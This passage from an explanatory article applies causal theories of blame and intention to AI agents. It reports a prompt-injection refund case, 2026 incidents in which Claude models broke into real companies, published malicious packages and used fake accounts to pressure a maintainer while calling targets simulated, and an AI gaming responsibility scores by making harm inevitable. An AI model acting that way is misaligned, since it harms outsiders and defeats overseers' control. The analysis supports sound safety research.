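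*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) suggests a reason for the gap. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agents' reasoning, a simple classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors from the reasoning at each step alone, so it could not have checked a step against earlier ones. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

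Natural failures can have a similar problem. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Only 11.1% of the 596 customer-service agent failures they examined contained an action that had made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and that failure is labelled near the end by convention.

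### Choosing again

Reading a log can suggest the cause of a failure, and one can also change a step and see what happens. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation.

Shah treats the run as a causal model. Its variables are what the agent sees before each step, what it does, what its tools return, and how bad the outcome is. The language model plays the part of the equation for each action, except that it chooses partly at random. To test a step, the program does the following:

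1. It keeps all earlier actions as they were.
2. It has the same language model choose again at that step.
3. It lets the run continue to the end, and repeats this many times.
4. It compares how often the outcome is bad with what happened in the original run.

This is difficult because everything after the changed step can change too. Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction 40% of the time and always issues a refund once it has decided on one.

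| Step chosen again | Runs that end in a wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide on a refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because replaying from there makes the agent decide again. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which choosing again still makes a reliable difference, the "point of commitment", which here is the decision. Who&When picks the earliest decisive error, so even a perfect replay and a perfect label could identify different steps.

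Having the agent choose again also reveals only failures that it might have avoided by chance. If this agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, every row of the table would be 100% and no step would stand out. Shah's program can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit what the agent has read or swap the language model. Deleting the hidden instruction would reveal the cause, but an investigator would have to think of trying it.

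When a failure occurs only because of two mistakes together, Shah uses the Shapley value, which Friedenberg and Halpern also use to divide a group's blameworthiness. The program keeps some steps as they were, has the model choose again at the others, and averages how much keeping each step adds to the risk of failure.

Shah checked both calculations on artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model where the second step settled the outcome, the program correctly identified that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shah's figures are consistent with each step having a 30% chance of going wrong when chosen again. Choosing both again would then give a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of a bad outcome. The two original mistakes would have raised that chance by 0.91, so each step's exact share would be 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and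 0.45 for these steps, and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

Testing each step separately would have overcounted. Choosing again at the first step also changes the second and lowers the risk by 0.91, while choosing again at only the second step lowers it by 0.7. These reductions add up to 1.61, far more than the total to be divided.

These checks show that the calculations work. It is still unknown whether the method finds the right step in a real team, because Shah reports no score on Who&When and the refund example involves only one agent.

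A replay must also restore the situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same save always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saves had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When this was restored too, every copy matched the original run. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

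In causal-model terms, the copies had the right equations but the wrong background values. Testing whether *this* run would have failed without a certain mistake requires keeping the run's own background values fixed. Shah's method lets them vary and measures how much more likely the mistake made failure. This measure resembles δ in the blameworthiness formula, but Shah estimates the probabilities from the system's behaviour rather than from the agent's beliefs.

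### Graphs and handoffs

Other methods look for causes without rerunning anything. CHIEF, one of the methods Luo and colleagues tested, has a language model turn the log into a causal graph. It found the right step in 29% to 32% of the Who&When runs, compared with 38% to 41% for a method that guides a model through the log in a single pass. Shah describes an earlier approach by Ma and colleagues that combines Shapley values with a causal structure inferred from logs. The shares it assigns are only as accurate as that structure, since a log doesn't record what would have happened otherwise.

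BLADE also builds a graph, but uses it to decide which handoffs to examine. For each handoff examined, a model judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the birthplace case, the graph alone shows that the second agent relied on the code's result, and the model's audit adds that the agent misread it.

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs in five sets, and it had the best or joint best step accuracy of eight methods in every set. The graph alone gave mixed results. Adding the audits improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets where they measured this. The gain is small, but it suggests that tracing the flow of information works better when combined with checking how each agent should have interpreted it.

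### The step to repair and the agent to blame

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it helps the agent succeed. A model reads a failed run by a single agent in a simulated online shop, then chooses one step and a replacement action. The agent resumes from that step five times with the replacement action. The score is the agent's success rate in these runs minus its success rate when it resumes from the same step with its original action, so the model gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

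The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points on 62 failed runs, but no difference between models was statistically reliable. GPT-6 Astra's choice of the step where a run went wrong matched the other models' choices most often, but it ranked eighth at repairing runs. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would work, but only one of these fixes would count as correct under a single root-cause label. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have made it succeed.

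The step that needs repair may not belong to the agent that made the mistake. Suppose a research agent looks up an exchange rate and a billing agent uses it to write an invoice. Engineers have told the billing agent to use whatever rate it receives. The research agent copies last year's rate, so the invoice is wrong. The research agent makes this mistake 10% of the time. The billing agent disregards its instructions and checks the rate 20% of the time, and a check always catches the error.

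| Measure | Research agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a wrong invoice if the agent chooses again | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.81 | 0.11 |

Shah's rule selects the billing agent's step because it is the latest one that makes a difference. That step is a sensible place for a repair, since a check there would catch a wrong rate whatever its source. But it would be odd to blame the billing agent for doing what it was told. The Shapley value assigns most of the responsibility to the research agent, which seems better, but it still assigns 0.11 to the billing agent for not disobeying.

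Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, if the billing agent knew how reliable its colleague was, δ for not checking is 0.1, and the cost of checking would reduce its blameworthiness further. The research agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on whether it could have known that the rate was old. If the web page gave no date, the degree might be close to zero, although the agent's step would still need repair. The replay also leaves out intention, so it would give the same numbers for a research agent that used old rates on purpose 10% of the time to inflate invoices.

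Failure attribution keeps the counterfactual test and sometimes the division into shares, but mostly leaves out the rest of the formal theory. Friedenberg and Halpern's shares take beliefs and costs into account, while Shah divides only a change in risk. Some methods do consider beliefs informally. CoLFA has its model judge each action by the information available at the time, and BLADE has a label for an agent that accepts a claim without verifying it, which is close to negligence.

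Engineers could probably use more of the theory, because logs usually record what each agent had read, and they can measure the time and money that another check would have taken. Many repairs don't require it, but engineers need it to decide which agent to trust with the next task, or whether they themselves were at fault.

The methods tested on Who&When cannot give that last answer, because they have to name an agent and a step in the log. In the invoice case, the engineers' instruction to the billing agent was arguably the worst mistake. A replay could test this by changing the instruction to "always check the rate". That change would prevent the wrong invoice even if the research agent made the same mistake.

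## Intrusions during cybersecurity tests in 2026

In a "capture the flag" exercise, an AI model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies unrelated to the exercise. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the testers had misconfigured the network. In at least two of the incidents, the model wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated.

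A person in this position would probably say they had made an honest mistake. Whether that excuses them depends on what they wanted, believed and should have noticed, and criminal law grades fault by these factors.

### Four grades of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which has influenced the law of many US states, distinguishes four grades of culpability. Each has a rough counterpart in the causal definitions.

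| Grade | The person's attitude to the harm | Nearest causal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims at it | Intended outcome |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of it | Probability of the harm, given the act, close to 1 |
| Recklessness | Consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | High blameworthiness by the person's own beliefs |
| Negligence | Should have been aware of such a risk | High blameworthiness by reasonable beliefs only |

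Knowledge depends on how likely the harm is if the person acts, not on how much the act adds to the risk (δ). A marksman who is sure that nine other bullets will kill the prisoner knows that the prisoner will die, although δ is 0.

English lawyers divide intention into direct and oblique. A man who blows up his own plane for the insurance money directly intends the explosion and the payout, but he also knows that the passengers will almost certainly die. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, a jury may find from this knowledge that he intended to kill them, which is called oblique intent.

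If his bomb has only an even chance of going off, the deaths are far from certain, even though they would be certain if his plan worked. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed asking whether the result would follow if the person succeeded in their purpose. One can use a causal model to answer this question by setting the explosion variable to 1 and calculating the probability of the deaths.

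Ashton argues that algorithms need a definition of intent whether or not they can be culpable. Some offences depend on the reason for an act, so without a definition nobody can design a trading program to avoid them, or recognise when it has committed one. Ashton defines direct and oblique intent, intent towards a means, and "ulterior" intent, as when someone enters a building in order to steal. The table compares what criminal law generally expects of intention with the two main causal definitions.

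| Criminal law's requirement | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on the agent's own beliefs | Yes | Yes, except in the behavioural version |
| The agent must think it can affect the outcome | Not always, as the sleeping viewers show | Yes |
| The outcome may be unlikely, or never happen | Yes, but only the best possible outcome counts | Yes, for circumstances in which the act would succeed |
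| Means count as well as ends | Usually | Usually |
| Mere side effects do not count as aims | Mostly | Mostly |
| Virtually certain side effects form a category of their own | No | No |

The missing category is easy to add because an epistemic state already contains the probabilities, and Ashton has proposed an extension of this kind. It is harder to establish what probabilities the agent assigned, particularly when its account of its own beliefs may be unreliable.

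### What the models believed

The four incidents comprised seven test runs by four models, and Anthropic has analysed three of the incidents in depth. The models made different mistakes:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it from the exercise network and the name matched that of its fictional target.
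- **An internal research model** ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It ran no systematic tests.

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, though AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. In this test, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43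 runs.

Anthropic first explained its incidents as mistakes, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and "recklessness", by which it means a readiness to pursue a task even when this could do harm. That definition is broader than the legal one. Opus 4.7 hardly ever questioned whether it had permission, so in legal terms its fault looks more like negligence.

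Neither Anthropic nor AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calculates degrees of blameworthiness. The application below is original, and its simplifying assumptions favour the formula. Let q be the probability that a target is real. If an attack is certain to harm a real target and holding back harms nobody, then δ = q. An agent loses little by giving up an exercise, so the reduction for cost should be small.

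At one point in the replayed transcript, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it revised the figure to 1–2% or less. Calculated from its stated beliefs, its degree of blameworthiness therefore fell from about 0.05 to 0.02 or less, although it had received no new evidence.

The evidence supported a much higher figure. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The 79% is not an estimate of q, because a simulation may contain realistic details and the prompt had said there was no internet access. But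 even if a reasonable agent had put q at only one half, δ would be ten times what the first answer implies.

This comparison comes closer to a "reasonable person" standard than courts can usually get, because it uses an agent with the same abilities but no commitment to a plan. Its weakness is that the copies did not have to combine the pieces of evidence or reconcile them with the prompt.

Another difficulty is that the model's professed beliefs changed. When researchers paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 had committed itself to uploading the package and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it published the package, almost none did. If each act is judged by the beliefs the model professed at the time, publishing the package was less blameworthy than planning to, and an agent could reduce its blame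 by talking itself out of its doubts.

Judging an agent by reasonable beliefs prevents this, and so does judging its decision to adopt the plan. American courts have a third solution, "willful blindness", which treats people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. It is unclear whether this doctrine applies to Mythos 5. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and when Anthropic looked for doubts in the model's internal activity, it got only weak results.

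Järviniemi and colleagues also found bias in how Mythos 5 reasoned about the maintainer. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether he was real. All supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. In one, it assumed that attacking him was part of the exercise and reasoned that, since a responsible designer would never make it attack a stranger, he could not be a stranger. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

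### Telling the model that the target was real

If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the AISI incident with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information.

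With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This considerably weakens the excuse of mistaken belief. In causal terms, an intervention on the evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the attack did not depend on the model being unaware of that evidence. If the answers reflect what the model believed while acting, its fault would be closer to acting knowingly than to negligence.

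The models' answers may not reflect what they believed during the task, because the researchers asked their questions separately from it, and in some replays the model still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

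Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident had a partly different result. Hints that the internet was real made the model much more likely to write that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. One line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route in every replay. Mythos 5 accepted an acknowledged risk of harming outsiders but mostly held back once told for certain that the target was real, which is roughly legal recklessness.

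Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or less.

When they did not attack, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Such obstacles can prevent an attack without making a model less willing to attempt one. Some of the later Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so their lower attack rates may not mean that they would behave better elsewhere.

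### What the attack was for

Mythos 5 might not have intended to harm anyone, even if it knew that its target was real. Suppose the model assigns a utility of 10 to the flag, −1 to an attack, and 0 to everything else. If it expects that getting its code into the outsider's project will lead to the flag, attacking has a utility of 9.

| Guaranteed without an attack | Value of not attacking |
|---|---|
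| Nothing | 0 |
| Harm to the outsider | 0 |
| The code in the outsider's project | 10 |
| The flag | 10 |

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this AI model intends to get the flag and to get its code into the project, but not to harm the outsider. The harm is a side effect, and it becomes obliquely intended if the AI model is practically certain that the outsider is real. The harm would also count as intended if the causal model used a single variable for having malicious code in one's project and being harmed, as in the looped trolley case. The attack would fail Quinn's test whether or not the harm is intended, because the plan uses the outsider and that use harms them.

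For many legal purposes, intending the intrusion would be enough. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by trying to gain unauthorised access to data or a program. They need not want to harm anyone, but they must know that they lack permission, and Opus 4.7 was mistaken about that.

The AISI replay can't confirm these assumptions about what the model valued, because it changed what the model was told about the target and the model still couldn't get the flag. The behavioural test of intention would instead guarantee that the flag was obtained, for example by telling the model that the testers had already received it. If the model then stopped attacking, the flag was probably its reason. If it continued, it might have wanted the intrusion for some other purpose, or it might just have been continuing what it was already doing.

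There is good evidence for the last possibility. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Replays with the flag secured would therefore have to vary when the model learned that it was secured. They would also need a control, such as news that the testers had received a flag from an unrelated exercise.

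The closest existing experiment used the internal research model. Anthropic changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model always gave up within four turns when replayed from the point where its original target had gone down. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs when replayed from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real. This suggests that pressure to complete the task, or to avoid a penalty, kept it going. But the new instructions let the model abandon the flag instead of giving it the flag, and the result may not apply to Mythos 5.

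Some of the other replays give indirect evidence about Mythos 5. After the unambiguous line about the public internet, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The research model, when shown only clear evidence that its environment was real, always started looking for simulated targets instead. An agent that wanted to hurt outsiders would probably not look for simulated targets, so purpose in the strict sense seems unlikely in these cases.

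### The AI, the user and the developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people divide responsibility when an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In their second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and its user had caused the losses and were to blame for them.

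| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both goal and method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The user and the AI form a chain, and in the first two versions the losses depend on both of them. A simple causal model would give each a degree of responsibility of 1, so it can't explain these differences. Blameworthiness fits the second version better, since a user who asks only for money may not expect a theft. It fits the first version less well, because both know what the hacking will do and so have about the same δ, yet people blamed the user nearly twice as much. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw an AI following detailed orders as having little autonomy, which the formula doesn't measure.

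Participants also favoured the AI when the roles were reversed. Even when the human and the AI performed the same action, they judged the human to be more of a cause. When the story included the AI's developer, they rated the developer as a major cause, and this lowered their causal ratings of the user but not of the AI.

The 2026 tests most resemble the second version, because the testers set a goal and the models chose how to pursue it. But the user in Carro and Lagnado's scenario did not tell the AI that the banks were imaginary. Someone who gives an agent false information about its surroundings provides part of its excuse, so people might shift some of the blame to that person.

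### Liability without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards rather than look for intentions in them. In their view, present systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depends on a guilty state of mind, a company could escape it by having software do what would be unlawful if an employee did it on purpose. They compare AI programs to agents who act for someone else and create risks. In practice, objective standards would require the people who design, deploy and use these programs to take reasonable care or to reduce the risk in specified ways.

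The law already uses such standards. It can presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which defendants pay even if they were not careless. One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is defamation, where American law protects speakers who criticise public figures unless they knew that a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and that reason does not apply directly to a program.

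This approach suits the 2026 incidents because nobody would have to decide what Mythos 5 believed. The main questions would be what risks the testers should have foreseen and which precautions they left out. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been isolated as intended. It also never specified in its prompts which systems were in scope. In the blameworthiness formula, δ for failing to check the isolation could be high and the cost of a check low. The result would depend on how likely an intrusion would have seemed to a reasonable tester, and Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

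One reply is Ashton's argument that an objective standard of risk cannot identify offences defined partly by intention. American law, for example, defines "spoofing" as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. An honest trader may place the same order and then cancel it after a change of mind. Restricting cancellations in general would also restrict lawful trading.

Another reply is that intentions are evidence of risk. A model that attacks an outsider only to finish its task should stop once it has another way to finish, whereas one whose goal is the intrusion itself will look for a way around each new safeguard. The two might have identical records so far, but an engineer deciding which precautions are reasonable needs to know the difference, even if a court awarding damages does not. Ayres and Balkin could accept this and still keep intention out of the test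 for liability.

Current law is mostly compatible with their approach, though it is piecemeal. Neither American nor English law treats an AI system as a person that can stand trial, so claims must be brought against people or companies, whether or not machines can deserve blame. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered when a trading program made a contract, and it looked to the programmer's. That worked because the program deterministically followed the programmer's instructions, but no programmer chose the steps that Mythos 5 took.

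Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company could not use it if an AI model broke into its systems.

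## A machine told to avoid responsibility

Beckers suggests that one natural way to build his definition into an AI system is to require the system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. He doesn't develop the idea, and it is not obvious how a capable optimiser would act under such a requirement.

Suppose an AI system runs a factory beside a fish pond. It can truck the factory's liquid waste away, or it can dump the waste in the pond, which is cheaper but certain to kill the fish. If it uses the truck, there is still a 10% chance that a heatwave will kill the fish. Dumping therefore has δ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and a system told to avoid responsibility should use the truck.

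Before the system can work this out, the designers have to choose the variables, write the equations and provide the probabilities. They also have to list the alternatives, because δ is 0 if dumping is the only act in the model. Finally, they have to supply a reference set for a rule about intention, costs and N for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, and α for Beckers' degree.

The system also needs a separate account of harm, because the definitions apply to good and bad outcomes alike. Beckers would use a causal analysis of harm that he published with Chockler and Halpern in 2022. The account has to cover how harmful an outcome is, not just whether it is harmful. In the ordinary trolley problem, Beckers' definition makes the agent responsible for five deaths if it does nothing and for one death if it pulls the lever. Neither option avoids responsibility, so the system needs a measure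 of how much worse five deaths are than one.

### Making the harm inevitable

Suppose the system also controls a pump that supplies the pond with oxygen. If it turns the pump off, nobody can restart it in time and the fish will certainly die. The system turns off the pump and then dumps the waste.

| Act | Compared with | Chance that the fish die | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping, with the pump on | Not dumping | 1 against 0.1 | 0.9 |
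| Dumping, with the pump off | Not dumping | 1 against 1 | 0 |
| Turning off the pump, if no dumping will follow | Leaving it on | 1 against 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Turning off the pump, if dumping will follow anyway | Leaving it on | 1 against 1 | 0 |
| Turning off the pump and dumping, as one policy | Doing neither | 1 against 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the designers score each act separately, dumping the waste scores 0 because the fish are already going to die. Turning off the pump scores 0.9 if the system would not have dumped the waste with the pump running. But if the system is going to dump the waste whatever happens to the pump, turning off the pump also scores 0, because the fish would have died anyway. The factory then saves the cost of the truck, and neither act counts against the system.

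Beckers' tie-break helps a little. If the waste kills the fish before the lack of oxygen would, dumping is still a cause of their death, and the system's degree of responsibility falls from 0.9 + α to α instead of to 0. With α = 0.1, it still falls tenfold, from 1 to 0.1.

The methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues use to stop an assassin from becoming less responsible by planning a second attempt also guard against this. With the pump off, saving the fish takes two changes instead of one, but under these methods an agent can't lower its degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its own acts that would have to change.

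A simpler remedy is to score the whole policy, which restores the 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework works just as well with strategies in place of single acts. But a system that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions has more than a million policies to compare, even if it ignores everything it observes. Two systems could also divide the work. If one turns off the pump expecting the other to dump, and the other dumps expecting the pump to be off, each has a policy with δ = 0, much like the fishermen.

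Scoring whole policies also makes the requirement to avoid responsibility more like an ordinary penalty for harm. The lowest chance of harm that any policy could achieve is a constant, so if we ignore costs, minimising δ is the same as minimising the chance of harm. For a single system, the two then differ only if the formula also discounts for costs or gives weight to causing the outcome.

### Ignorance, losses and side effects

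Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pond has fish, and the system could check with a camera. The designers forbid any act with δ above 0.2. If the system doesn't check, dumping raises the chance of dead fish from 0.02 to 0.2, so δ is 0.18 and the rule allows it. If it checks and sees fish, δ is 0.9 and the rule forbids it. The system can therefore keep dumping, its cheapest option, available by leaving the camera off.

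A penalty proportional to δ would remove this advantage if the system's probabilities are accurate. Looking might raise δ to 0.9 or lower it to 0, but the average is still 0.18, and the system might learn that it can dump the waste safely. But the penalty would still reward false beliefs, because a system convinced that the pond is empty would receive almost no penalty for dumping. Training could therefore favour the kind of biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in the 2026 incidents.

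Judging the system by the beliefs it should have had solves both problems, but designers can't set those beliefs by hand for every situation. They could have a second model estimate the probabilities, but then the first system would gain by controlling what evidence the second one receives.

Costs create another loophole. Suppose calling the truck would lower the system's utility by 80, and N = 100. Its degree of blameworthiness for dumping falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 20/100 = 0.18. If further training gives money more weight in its utilities, so that calling the truck would lower them by 96, the degree falls to 0.036. As with the football fan who would hate to miss a match, giving more weight to the wrong thing makes the system less blameworthy. The designers can prevent this by measuring costs themselves, in money, time or danger to people, instead of using the system's own utilities.

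A rule that forbids only intended harm would allow the dumping outright. The system's goal is to save money, and dumping would serve that goal equally well if the fish were going to die anyway, so their death is a side effect, even if it is certain. A rule about intention is better suited to a wrong that is intentional by definition, such as deception.

### Deception in two small games

Ward and other researchers defined deception with causal models in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and compare two ways to prevent deception. An agent S deceives another agent T about a statement if three conditions hold:

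- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the statement, and it is false.
- S does not believe the statement.

Under a behavioural definition of belief, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false.

In the first game, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. It either defends or retreats. A rival sees what it does, but not how strong it is, and gains from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the rival doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

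An honest signaller averages 2.8 points, because the rival attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A signaller that always defends averages 2.9, because the rival never attacks a defender. Always defending is deceptive when the signaller is weak, because the rival acts as though it had seen a strong signaller and the signaller intends to prevent the attack. We can infer this intention because the signaller would do better to be honest if the rival were certain not to attack.

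Without safeguards, the signaller learned to deceive. The first safeguard trained it as if its act had no effect on the rival, and it learned the honest policy of retreating when weak. The second, a "shield", began with a policy known to be safe and replaced it with a better one only if a program found no deception in any possible setting. This also produced the honest policy.

The two methods produced different results in the second game, in which the signaller knows a number and the other player has to bet on it. The signaller usually gains if the bet is right, but 10% of the time it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. With the first safeguard, the signaller had nothing to learn, because it could gain only by influencing the other player. With the shield, it learned to report the number honestly.

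Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Each game has a single round, the other player's policy never changes, and the program checks every setting, which may be impossible in a realistic problem. The check also covers only a statement the designers specify, so the signaller could still mislead the other player about something else. A system that believes a falsehood does not deceive anyone by repeating it, so a rule against deception gives an optimiser another incentive to hold convenient beliefs.

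### Removing an incentive

The first safeguard comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. To evaluate an act *a*, the training program computes

reward if the agent does *a* and Z has the values it would have had under a default act

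where Z stands for the delicate variables. The agent then gains nothing by changing Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive over Z. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as creating an agent that does not intend to affect Z, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way is worth 1 and taking the short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the calculation of its reward holds the person's position fixed, pushing brings no benefit, so the agent takes the long way.

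The agent still uses the short way if it happens to be clear. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this flexibility useful in many cases, but the objective also gives the agent no reason to be careful near the river.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in their tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Their tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method removes an incentive to change people's tastes, but the recommender can still change them as a side effect.

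The method would not protect the fish. The factory saves money by avoiding the truck, and the death of the fish contributes nothing to that saving, so there is no incentive to remove. But the method might protect the responsibility score, because the system turns off the pump only to lower the score for dumping. The designers could calculate δ with the pump in the state it would have been in under a default policy. Dumping would then score 0.9 whether or not the system had turned off the pump, but 0 if the pump had broken down by itself.

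This requires knowing what would have happened under the default policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't establish this when effects extend over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Planning around other agents

A system that acts alongside other agents has more ways to avoid responsibility. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) distinguishes two main kinds of causal responsibility. An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its plan guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, although some combination of plans would have prevented it. It is *passively* responsible if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it, given what the others did.

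An optimiser could get around either definition. If a guard could in principle restart the pump, turning it off no longer guarantees that the fish die, so the system isn't actively responsible even if the guard is asleep. If a second factory also dumps enough waste to kill the fish, neither factory is passively responsible. The paper illustrates this second gap with three men who push a car off a cliff. To close it, the paper adds "contributive" responsibility, based on Braham and van Hees's work.

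Mu, Najib and Oren (2024), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, applied active and passive responsibility to games that involve chance. In their 2026 paper, Mu and Najib used Shapley shares instead and gave each agent the utility

expected reward − λ × its share of responsibility

where λ is the weight on responsibility. They calculate the share for a whole strategy, so the factory gains nothing by turning off the pump first. Its share for the dead fish is 0.9 either way.

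Their example of two cars at the snowy junction shows the effect of the weight. Suppose braking delays each car by 1 unit, and the only other consideration is responsibility for a crash. Under their formula, braking lowers each car's share of that responsibility.

| Car | If the other car doesn't brake | If the other car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| First (80% chance of stopping) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Second (40% chance of stopping) | 0.24 | 0.08 |

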